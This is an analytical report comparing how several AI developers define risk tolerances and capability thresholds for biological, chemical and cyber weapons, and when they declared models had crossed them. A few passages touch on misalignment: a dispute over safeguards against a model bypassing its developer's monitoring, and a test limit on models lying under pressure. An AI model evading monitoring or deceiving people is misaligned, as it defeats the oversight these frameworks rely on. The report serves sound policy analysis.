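| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Meta | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| xAI | 90% | 75% | 50% | 71% |

The scores measure how clearly a company defines its tolerance, not how much risk it accepts. A company that announced it would accept a 50% chance each year of a million deaths could score 100%. Google could score 3% whether it was extremely cautious or extremely reckless. Meta scored 30% by earning nearly full marks for its verbal definitions and none for numbers, so its score doesn't reflect progress toward a numerical tolerance.

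All five companies scored zero on a separate measure of how they set their tolerances. The institute looked for consultation with the public or regulators, and for an explanation of any significant departure from the risk norms of other industries.

The institute also gave Google 90% for using risk modeling to show that its thresholds keep risks below its tolerance, but only 3% for defining that tolerance. The 90% is puzzling because a company can't show that a risk is below a limit it hasn't set. The graders may have been rewarding Google for working out how a model could lead to severe harm, which is useful but doesn't reveal how much of that harm Google would accept.

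In a later comparison, from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described the companies' tolerances without giving percentages. It treated Anthropic's capability thresholds as the most risk the company would accept under its existing safeguards. This leaves out the hardest step, which is working out how likely the company thinks a model with those capabilities is to cause harm. The institute also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it set its thresholds.

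Both comparisons are somewhat out of date, because Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks and Google has revised its own. The new versions might score differently on their verbal definitions, but they don't appear to add a tolerated probability of harm.

### The company that gives numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, does state numerical limits. Under its framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It should also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

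These are limits on behavior in a test, not probabilities of harm. Suppose each attempt to get a restricted answer independently has a 5% chance of success. An attacker who needs one answer and rephrases the question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. An attacker who needs ten different answers and can ask for each only once has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting them all. The same limit of 1 in 20 could therefore describe a very weak safeguard or an almost perfect one. To estimate the harm, an analyst would also need to know what the attacker could do with the answers and how many people might try.

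The limit on dishonesty is even further from a risk tolerance. A model that lied in 40% of the test cases would pass, but the consequences would depend on what it lied about and whether anyone noticed. The institute observed in November that xAI hadn't connected its numerical limits to particular threat scenarios or safeguards. The 71% score comes from the July edition, before xAI published this version of its framework, so it doesn't apply to these exact limits. It also isn't evidence that xAI has told the public how much harm it accepts.

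xAI's numbers do have one practical advantage. An outsider with the same test could check whether a model meets the limit, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a risk is within its unpublished "acceptable levels".

### What still has to be inferred

Likelihood is missing for all four companies. Severity is partly available for some of them, as the table shows.

| Company | Severity | Likelihood |
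|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated as a minimum, with millions of deaths mentioned for Critical biology | Must be inferred |
| Anthropic | Stated by comparison for novel weapons; must be inferred for other hazards | Must be inferred |
| Google DeepMind | Must be inferred; only the order of "significant" and "severe" is known | Must be inferred |
| Meta | Types of harm stated; their size must be inferred | Must be inferred |

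OpenAI's minimum is useful, but we can't infer from it how large a disaster its staff expect, and the probability the company could tolerate depends on that size. If it accepted one expected death a year from some hazard, it could allow a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 2,000 people, but only a 1 in 2 million chance of one that killed 2 million.

Google's undefined terms further complicate any comparison with OpenAI. If Google also accepted one expected death a year, but considered 200 deaths severe, it could allow a 1 in 200 chance of such a disaster each year. It would then seem ten times more willing to risk a "severe" event than OpenAI would at 2,000 deaths, even though both accepted the same expected harm. An analyst comparing their thresholds should therefore choose one death toll and ask how likely each company would have to consider an attack of that size.

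## Comparing the biological and chemical weapons thresholds

All four companies have a threshold for AI that helps people make or use existing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also describe AI that helps develop new ones, while Google has no separate level for that. The table splits each threshold into the five parts described earlier.

| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Baseline | Scale of harm | Response |
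|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons** | | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | None in the threshold | Safeguards before outside release |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | ASL-3 protections |
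| Google, CBRN tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Get further in reference scenarios | No generative AI | Significant but not severe | Assessment of residual risk |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Get further in reference scenarios | No generative AI | Severe | Safety case before outside release |
| Meta, High (medium-impact weapons) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex laboratory work, or make weak attacks worse | No general-purpose AI | Catastrophic | Safeguards before release |
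| **Novel weapons** | | | | | |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without people | None stated | Millions of deaths, in the description of the risk | Halt development until standards exist |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a weapon without a world-leading specialist | Best models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | ASL-3 protections for more uses |
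| Meta, High (novel agents) | A group with extensive resources | Speed up development of a new biological agent | No general-purpose AI | Catastrophic | Safeguards before release |

Both of Meta's rows lead to the High level because any of the five chemical and biological scenarios Meta lists can put a model there. Some of these scenarios involve highly skilled groups making known, high-impact weapons. Meta's Critical level has no row because it doesn't depend on how advanced the weapon is.

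Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Meta labels its outcomes CB 1 to CB 3, but these labels are unrelated to Anthropic's.

### Making a weapon and using it

The extra step in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, deploying the weapon as well as making it, may not make much difference.

Suppose 2% of determined but untrained teams could make some weapon without AI, and half of those could then use it effectively, so 1% of teams would succeed overall. If a model raised the share that could make the weapon to 10%, 5% of teams would succeed, even though the model gave no help with deployment. Anthropic could reasonably decide that this model significantly helps people create and deploy weapons.

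The extra step matters more when deployment is the main obstacle. If only 1 in 100 teams with the weapon could use it, the same model would raise overall success from 0.02% to 0.1%. Anthropic might then consider the help too small to count, while OpenAI would still see five times as many novices making the weapon.

Unlike OpenAI's threshold, Anthropic's also covers people who obtain a weapon without making it. A model that helped someone buy or steal one might therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

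The two thresholds probably differ more in the scale of harm they cover than in their verbs. A poison that could injure a dozen people is a known chemical threat, but it doesn't have serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI may not apply its threshold this literally. When it classified ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it described the High level as meaningful help for a novice to create *severe* biological harm. If its staff always read the threshold that way, most of the gap with Anthropic's disappears.

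OpenAI also uses biological evaluations as the indicators for its whole biological and chemical category, explaining in a footnote that biological threats could be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore fit the written definition of the High level without being classified as High in practice.

### Which people the model has to help

OpenAI and Anthropic both define the people their thresholds refer to by their technical training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and someone with that background is close to what OpenAI means by a novice.

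Google's resource-based definition overlaps with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's novices include anyone with a basic relevant background, and many such people have little money. A model that helps all novices therefore also helps some people with low resources. However, a model could help experts with low resources without helping novices.

None of the companies specifies what share of people a model must help to reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" also leaves the share open. Two companies could therefore use the same wording and still act at very different levels of ability.

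### How much the baselines matter

The differences between the baselines seem to matter less. Meta's baseline, a world without general-purpose AI, is close to Google's and OpenAI's. Anthropic uses a later baseline, the best models of 2023, but only for novel weapons.

Suppose 2% of teams would succeed with 2021 tools, 2.5% with the best 2023 models, and 8% with a new model. The new model adds 6 percentage points over the first baseline and 5.5 over the second. The choice of baseline would matter much more if 2023 models had already been very useful for making weapons. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks.

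All the dated baselines also stay fixed as technology improves. A new model can therefore cross a threshold even if it only matches models that rivals have already released. A company that wants to account for those models has to do so later, when it considers marginal risk.

### Google's threshold includes the attackers

Google's level 1 depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". This makes it a different kind of threshold from the others, because expected harm depends on what people do as well as on what the model can do. A simple way to write it is

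*additional expected harm = n × Δq × h*

where *n* is the number of attempts each year by people with low to medium resources, *Δq* is the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and *h* is the harm from a successful attack.

For example, suppose that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The model then adds 100 expected deaths a year. If only two groups attempt an attack, it adds ten. Whether Google places the same model above or below level 1 could therefore depend on how many groups are attempting attacks at the time.

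OpenAI also considers the frequency of attacks, but in a separate column of its framework that describes the risk associated with each threshold. The entry for High in that column refers to more likely and more frequent terrorism. The threshold itself concerns only what novices can create, so the ability needed for High would stay the same if OpenAI came to believe that there were fewer terrorists.

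Google also doesn't say how large the addition has to be. Taken literally, the threshold would count even one extra expected death in a million years, so almost any model that knew some biology would reach level 1. Google presumably has a minimum in mind, because otherwise it would have little use for alert thresholds set below level 1. Without knowing that minimum, an outsider can't tell whether level 1 is easier or harder to reach than OpenAI's High.

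### Whether reaching one threshold means reaching another

An analyst can order two thresholds from their texts alone if one *entails* the other. A threshold entails another if any model that reaches the first must also reach the second. Someone who can lift 100 kilograms can also lift 50, so a 50-kilogram threshold can't come later than a 100-kilogram one. But being able to lift 100 kilograms doesn't entail being able to run a marathon, or the reverse, so those two thresholds have no fixed order.

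The table shows the results of this test for the thresholds for known weapons. Each row assumes that a model has reached the threshold on the left, and the columns show whether it must also have reached the others. Meta's High threshold includes all five of its scenarios.

| If a model reaches | OpenAI High | Anthropic, known weapons | Google level 1 | Meta High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | n/a | No | Unclear | Probably |
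| Anthropic, known weapons | Almost certainly | n/a | Probably | Probably |
| Google level 1 | No | No | n/a | No |
| Meta High | No | No | No | n/a |

A model that reaches Anthropic's threshold almost certainly reaches OpenAI's too, because people with basic training who can make and deploy a catastrophic weapon can also create a known threat. The exceptions are models that only help people obtain a weapon rather than make one, or that help significantly without enabling anyone who would otherwise have failed. A model can reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's, as the poison example showed. As the thresholds are written, a model would therefore reach OpenAI's before Anthropic's or at the same time.

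A model that meets Anthropic's threshold probably also meets Google's level 1. If ordinary science graduates get significant help with catastrophic weapons, the expected harm from severe attacks should rise, as long as some of those graduates have modest resources and would attempt an attack. The model might not meet level 1 if Google required a very large increase in expected harm. OpenAI's High is harder to compare with level 1, since it could include weapons that never cause severe harm.

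A model could reach Google's level 1 without reaching any of the other thresholds, because level 1 covers radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, the model might help a small group build a radiological device but be no help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a separate research category with no High or Critical level.

A model would probably reach Meta's High threshold no later than OpenAI's. A novice who can create a known threat can usually carry out the complex laboratory work in Meta's first scenario, unless the weapon is too weak to count as medium-impact. A model could also reach Meta's High threshold by helping a rich, highly skilled group scale up production, even if that help isn't useful to novices or to the low- and medium-resource actors in Google's threshold.

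Google's lower tracked level probably comes before OpenAI's High too. If every novice could create known threats, there would be a material risk of significant attacks, assuming some novices wanted to carry them out.

On the most natural readings, Meta's High and Google's tracked level come first, then OpenAI's High, then Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Google's level 1 probably comes before Anthropic's threshold, but the texts don't show where it falls relative to OpenAI's or Meta's.

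### Comparing the thresholds for novel weapons

Anthropic has the most detailed threshold for novel weapons. To cross it, a model has to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's highest-priority class. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help.

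A model that reached Anthropic's threshold would probably reach OpenAI's as well. Recent PhDs from leading universities are likely to count as experts, and designing and deploying a new weapon includes developing it. But there may be exceptions. Anthropic's threshold covers new chemical weapons, which are awkward to compare with biological agents. A disease could also cause as much harm as COVID-19 by spreading widely, without the high mortality that OpenAI has in mind.

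A model could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without meeting Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. It might enable one of the world's leading specialists to develop something new without being able to do that specialist's work for anyone else. An automated laboratory that made a regulated agent would also meet OpenAI's threshold, even if the agent wasn't new. Judging by the texts, models would therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level before Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, or at the same time.

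Meta's scenario for novel weapons is the easiest to meet. The model only has to "meaningfully accelerate" a well-funded group's development of a new biological agent. Cutting the time needed from five years to three might be enough for Meta, even though the group would have succeeded without AI. A model that reached either of the other two thresholds through a novel biological weapon would probably meet Meta's scenario too. But Meta would normally rate that model High, so its response needn't resemble OpenAI's response to a model rated Critical.

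Both of Google's CBRN thresholds concern people with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only very well-funded teams might not reach either. This possible gap may not matter much in practice, since a model that could help experts invent a weapon would probably also help less capable groups with existing weapons.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons may also have become harder to reach in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. This part of the threshold is now stricter, because a model could assist such a team without being able to replace the specialist.

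The change is important because of its timing. In June, Anthropic judged in the system card *Claude Fable 5* that its Mythos 5 model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, although it thought the model could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That might have been enough to meet the threshold under the earlier wording. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, and its staff may have applied the stricter test all along.

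### When each company acted

Anthropic was the first of the four to declare that a model might have reached a biological threshold. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in its threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, that threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists ten kinds of evaluation, including a trial measuring how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, expert probing, and tests of biological knowledge.

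Anthropic published more evidence than some of its rivals at the time. The July 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a high level of detail and comparisons with both people and other AI models, while Google received a "moderate" for detail. More detail makes a company's conclusion easier to check, but the conclusion can still rest on judgement, as Anthropic's did.

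OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. BGR reported that OpenAI had placed its earlier model o3 below High.

Google made its first announcement of this kind in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated August 1. The model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, which is set below the level itself. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the level and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.

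An alert is nevertheless the closest equivalent to Anthropic's statement that it couldn't rule something out. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google considers a model below the alert threshold to have an acceptable safety profile. Google kept its CBRN safeguards active for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the first alert wasn't an isolated event.

Meta's threshold is harder to place. Meta adopted its current thresholds in April 2026, the month it released Muse Spark, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had been treating some of their models as biologically dangerous for most of a year. Even a High rating for Muse Spark would show only that Meta's threshold lies at or below that model's ability. Evidence that the finished product refuses dangerous requests wouldn't establish where the threshold lies, because Meta first rates a model without its safeguards.

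Anthropic's decisions about later models have mostly matched its first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections. In 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also applied the known-weapons classification to the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

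The finding on novel weapons has become less certain as the models have improved. Anthropic described its judgement of Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and it reached the same result for the next version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of the case rested on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in tests run by people. These weaknesses are relevant because world-leading specialists presumably have these skills. But different testers might get more out of the same model, so the result is harder to reproduce than a score on an automated test.

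OpenAI doesn't appear to have declared a Critical level in biology. The overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at Critical for cybersecurity but announces no such level for biological weapons.

### Where the texts and the dates disagree

For known weapons, the order in which the companies acted is almost the reverse of the order in their texts.

| Weapons | Order from the texts, earliest first | Order from practice |
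|---|---|---|
| Known | Meta High and Google's tracked level; OpenAI High; Anthropic. Google level 1 probably comes before Anthropic, but its exact place is unclear | Anthropic (May 2025), OpenAI (July 2025), Google's alert (August 2025); Meta unclear |
| Novel | Meta's scenario, OpenAI Critical, Anthropic | No clear declared crossing; Anthropic already applies some of the protections |

The dates when companies declared crossings are weak evidence that Anthropic is more cautious than its text suggests, because companies release models on their own schedules. If two companies had the same threshold, one that finished a capable model in May would declare a crossing before one that finished an equally capable model in July. Google's tracked level also didn't exist in 2025, so Google couldn't have declared then that a model had reached it.

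A better comparison uses the models on either side of each company's decision. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but gave Sonnet 4 lighter protections, so its trigger point was above Sonnet 4 and no higher than Opus 4. OpenAI's trigger point was above o3 and no higher than ChatGPT agent. If a common test showed that o3 was at least as capable in biology as Opus 4, OpenAI's trigger point must have been higher. If it showed that ChatGPT agent was no more capable than Sonnet 4, Anthropic's must have been higher. With any other result, the two ranges would overlap and either company could have been more cautious.

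This calculation assumes that each company assessed its own models accurately, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both unsure of their assessments. Their trigger points therefore depend on both where each company set its threshold and how much doubt it was willing to accept. A high threshold can still lead to early action if the company requires strong evidence that a model is below it.

For novel weapons, Anthropic also acts earlier than its written policy requires. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company introduced protections for both of its thresholds with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had concluded that only the lower one was met. The essay proposes a series of warning levels between the two thresholds so that outsiders could see what prompted such a decision. Google's alerts already partly serve this purpose, although Google can move an alert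 after a model has reached it.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 shows that it does not always accept the risk from a model below its novel-weapons threshold with only the protections it uses for known weapons. An analyst who read only its text would assume that it does. There is no comparable evidence for OpenAI in biology yet, so the order of the two companies' novel-weapons thresholds still has to be inferred from their wording.

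## Comparing the cyberattack thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Meta have thresholds for cyberattacks, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not. These three thresholds differ in form more than the biological ones do. OpenAI lists things a model can do, Google refers to the additional harm it expects a model to cause, and Meta mostly describes attacks that a model would make cheaper or faster.

OpenAI and Meta use some terms from computer security. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that its makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. An *exploit* is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. A *hardened* system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack.

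| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Baseline | Scale of harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Nobody named | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks, with no date | None in the threshold | Security controls, misuse safeguards for outside release, misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
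| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody named; the model works alone or from a single goal | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets | None stated | "Catastrophe", in the description of the risk | Halt development until standards exist |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Nobody named | Carry out high-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI | Severe | Safety case before outside release |
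| Meta, High | Attackers in general | Break into typically protected systems, exploit zero-days in popular software, or run scams on a large scale | What is feasible without frontier AI | Large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" | Safeguards before release |

### What the model has to be able to do

As worded, OpenAI's High level could cover more than the two kinds of automation it names. Suppose a model lets each member of a criminal group do the work of five people, but people still choose every step. If the group's bottleneck was a shortage of skilled hackers, the model has arguably removed it without automating a whole operation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the threshold more narrowly and raises the concern that models could greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate anything. It also calls the High level vague and the Critical level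 extremely high.

The same case is easier to decide under Meta's High threshold, at least for break-ins. A model can reach that threshold by contributing substantially to a damaging break-in that takes attackers much less money or time than it would without frontier AI. If a break-in used to take a group $300,000 and four months, and a model cut that to $60,000 and three weeks, Meta would have a reason to rate the model High even if people directed it throughout. The victim's security also only has to be typical for its kind of organization, which may be much weaker than "reasonably hardened".

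Meta's zero-day scenario does require automation. The model has to find and exploit flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average. This is the only number in any of the cyber thresholds, but it would be awkward to use because one team might find in a week a flaw that another team never finds.

Meta's High threshold also covers fraud, so a model could reach it by running romance or investment scams against huge numbers of people, even if it couldn't break into a computer. OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds don't mention scams.

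Google's cyber threshold has the shortest wording of the three and doesn't specify an attacker, whereas its biological threshold concerns people with low to medium resources. Helping a government's hackers could therefore count as much as helping a teenager. Google also has no lower tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model whose help led to significant but not severe attacks would reach a Google threshold if the attacks were chemical, but not if they were cyberattacks.

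Under the entailment test used for biological weapons, a model that reaches OpenAI's Critical level by developing zero-day exploits must also reach OpenAI's High level, and almost certainly reaches Meta's High threshold. A model at OpenAI's High level probably reaches Meta's threshold too, because Meta includes easier targets. But a model could reach Meta's threshold without reaching OpenAI's High level, since one that was good only at scams might be of no use for scaling break-ins. Meta's threshold is therefore the lowest, followed by OpenAI's High and then OpenAI's Critical. Google's level has no fixed place in this order because it depends on more than the model.

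### Tasks and expected harm

Defenders use the same skills as attackers, which makes the difference between OpenAI's and Google's thresholds larger for cyberattack than it was for biology.

Suppose criminals using a new model find 200 exploitable flaws in hospital software in a year, and defenders using the same model fix 150 of them before anyone attacks, leaving 50. If criminals could already exploit 40 a year without AI, the model has added ten. But if hospitals are slow to install updates and fix only 50 in time, 150 flaws remain and the model has added 110.

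The model's ability is the same in both cases, so OpenAI should give it the same rating. Google might decide that it reaches cyber uplift level 1 only in the second case. Google doesn't explain in its framework how to calculate the added harm, so it may not subtract the help a model gives to defenders. It does consider defense when it chooses its response. It recommends only security level 2+ for these models, partly because automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole one.

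OpenAI's threshold is easier to check than Google's. An outsider with access to the model and a set of hardened systems could test whether the model breaks into them unaided, although people would still disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened" and "many". Nobody can check Google's threshold this way because, like its biological threshold, it depends on what attackers do as well as on the model.

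A threshold in Google's form, though, is easier to turn into a risk tolerance. If Google announced that "additional expected harm" meant at least $1 billion a year, an analyst would know roughly how much expected harm it accepts from a model without extra safeguards. With OpenAI's threshold, the analyst has to estimate how much harm the model's abilities would cause. One analyst might guess that a High model would lead to 1,000 extra break-ins a year at $2 million each, or $2 billion. Another might guess 50,000 break-ins, or $100 billion. Their estimates of the harm OpenAI accepts would differ by a factor of 50, even though they agree about what the model can do.

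Google's advantage is smaller in practice than it appears, because even with the $1 billion figure, outsiders would see only which models Google placed above the level. If Google underestimated a model's harm, it would leave that model below the level and accept more than $1 billion of actual risk.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also hard to apply, because the framework doesn't give a period over which to count losses or specify whether losses from separate attacks add up. At $2 million per break-in, it would take 100,000 break-ins to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI probably does add up the losses, because the risk it associates with the High level is an increase in the volume of existing cyberattacks, few of which are disasters on their own. Google's phrase "high impact cyber attacks" suggests that each attack has to be serious.

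Safeguards against cyberattack may also cost more than those against biological weapons, because many more people have a legitimate reason to look for software flaws than to study dangerous pathogens. When OpenAI opened a program of trusted access for security work, it argued that the world needs to adopt AI's cyber abilities quickly, since other developers will soon offer many capable models, some with freely downloadable weights. In the cost model, a company that believes this will wait longer before adding safeguards, even if it gives full weight to victims' losses.

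### What OpenAI declared, and on what evidence

OpenAI prepared for its High level before any model had reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning on December 10. Scores on one kind of hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

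OpenAI also restated the High level in plainer terms, saying that a High model could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Meaningful assistance is a lower bar than automating a whole operation. If OpenAI's staff were using this version, the High level applied earlier than the original wording suggests.

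The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, just as it had when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

Six months later, OpenAI did the same at the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra after expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical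 capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1, when it published some of its results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for publicly known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working exploits for them.

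These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software. They fall somewhat short of the written threshold, which requires exploits of *all* severity levels in *many* hardened critical systems without human intervention. The public examples involve only a few systems. OpenAI's September 1 summary of the threshold leaves out the severity levels and replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's staff may have had unpublished results, or may have decided that success against a browser and an operating system made success elsewhere very likely.

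Either way, the Critical level was closer than its wording suggested. Before it was sure the model had reached that level, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its trigger point for Critical was therefore above GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and no higher than Astra's in early August.

A model rated below Critical can still be harmful. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, was involved in the Hugging Face breach, whereas Astra was not.

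OpenAI has since rated a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical. It built the model to find and exploit flaws, and released it on November 5 to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High, even though it had trained that model to refuse fewer risky requests from authorized users. OpenAI bases the ratings on what a model can do, and decides separately how willing the model is to help and who may use it.

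Google and Meta made weaker statements about their models. In February 2026, the month GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1 but not the level itself. In April, Meta said that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability to carry out the company's cyber threat scenarios.

OpenAI's and Google's February statements could both be true of the same model, so they don't show that OpenAI was more cautious than Google. OpenAI declared that a model might be able to do certain tasks, while Google declared that a different model did not yet add enough expected harm. Meta's statement is more surprising because its threshold, as written, seems to be the lowest of the three. Muse Spark may have been weaker at hacking than the OpenAI models of the time, or Meta may require a larger contribution to an attack than its wording suggests.

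### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

After OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards its framework requires at that level. The group argued that this violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The argument is about safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, not misuse by customers. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, with no further condition. But the table's description of the associated risk refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without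 human direction.

OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown the necessary autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The critics' reading fits the literal text better, since the requirement has no exception and OpenAI could easily have written one. But OpenAI's reading fits the rule's apparent purpose better, because safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model that acts on its own, and a model that can't act for long without direction poses less of that danger. The framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, but that passage appears in the entry on long-range autonomy, so it could support either reading.

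The two readings have different implications for OpenAI's risk tolerance. If the critics are right, OpenAI accepted a risk that its own framework required it to reduce. If OpenAI is right, reaching High isn't enough to require these safeguards, and an analyst who read only the list of requirements would overestimate how much OpenAI does at that level. When OpenAI later explained its internal safeguards for Astra, it cited both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. This fits OpenAI's reading but doesn't confirm it, because a Critical model requires safeguards during development under either reading.

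### Whether Anthropic's missing threshold means a high tolerance

Anthropic's missing threshold is a missing observation, compatible with any risk tolerance, including a very low one. Treating it as an infinitely high threshold would make Anthropic look like the least cautious of the four companies, prepared to release a model with any degree of hacking ability.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is much more informative. In April, it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic said that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it wanted defenders to fix important systems before similarly capable models became common. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision.

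*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports another such restriction. On September 1, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but reserved Mythos 5.1 for organizations it had chosen.

A company with unlimited tolerance for cyber risk would have had little reason to do this, since selling the model to everyone would presumably have earned more, at least in the short term. So Anthropic seems to have a level of hacking ability above which it won't offer a model to the public, though it hasn't written that level down.

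Other factors could partly explain the restriction. A shortage of computing power might have made a general release impractical, and a model known to be too dangerous for the public attracts a lot of attention. Anthropic also has legal reasons to consider cyberattack, whatever its main policy contains, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some attacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight.

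Outsiders can infer something about the risk Anthropic accepted in April, but without a cyber threshold in its policy, they have much less basis for predicting what it will accept next year. OpenAI would have to explain itself or rewrite its framework if it released a Critical model without adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic could release its next Mythos model to everyone without departing from any cyber threshold.

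### The same tests for different companies' models

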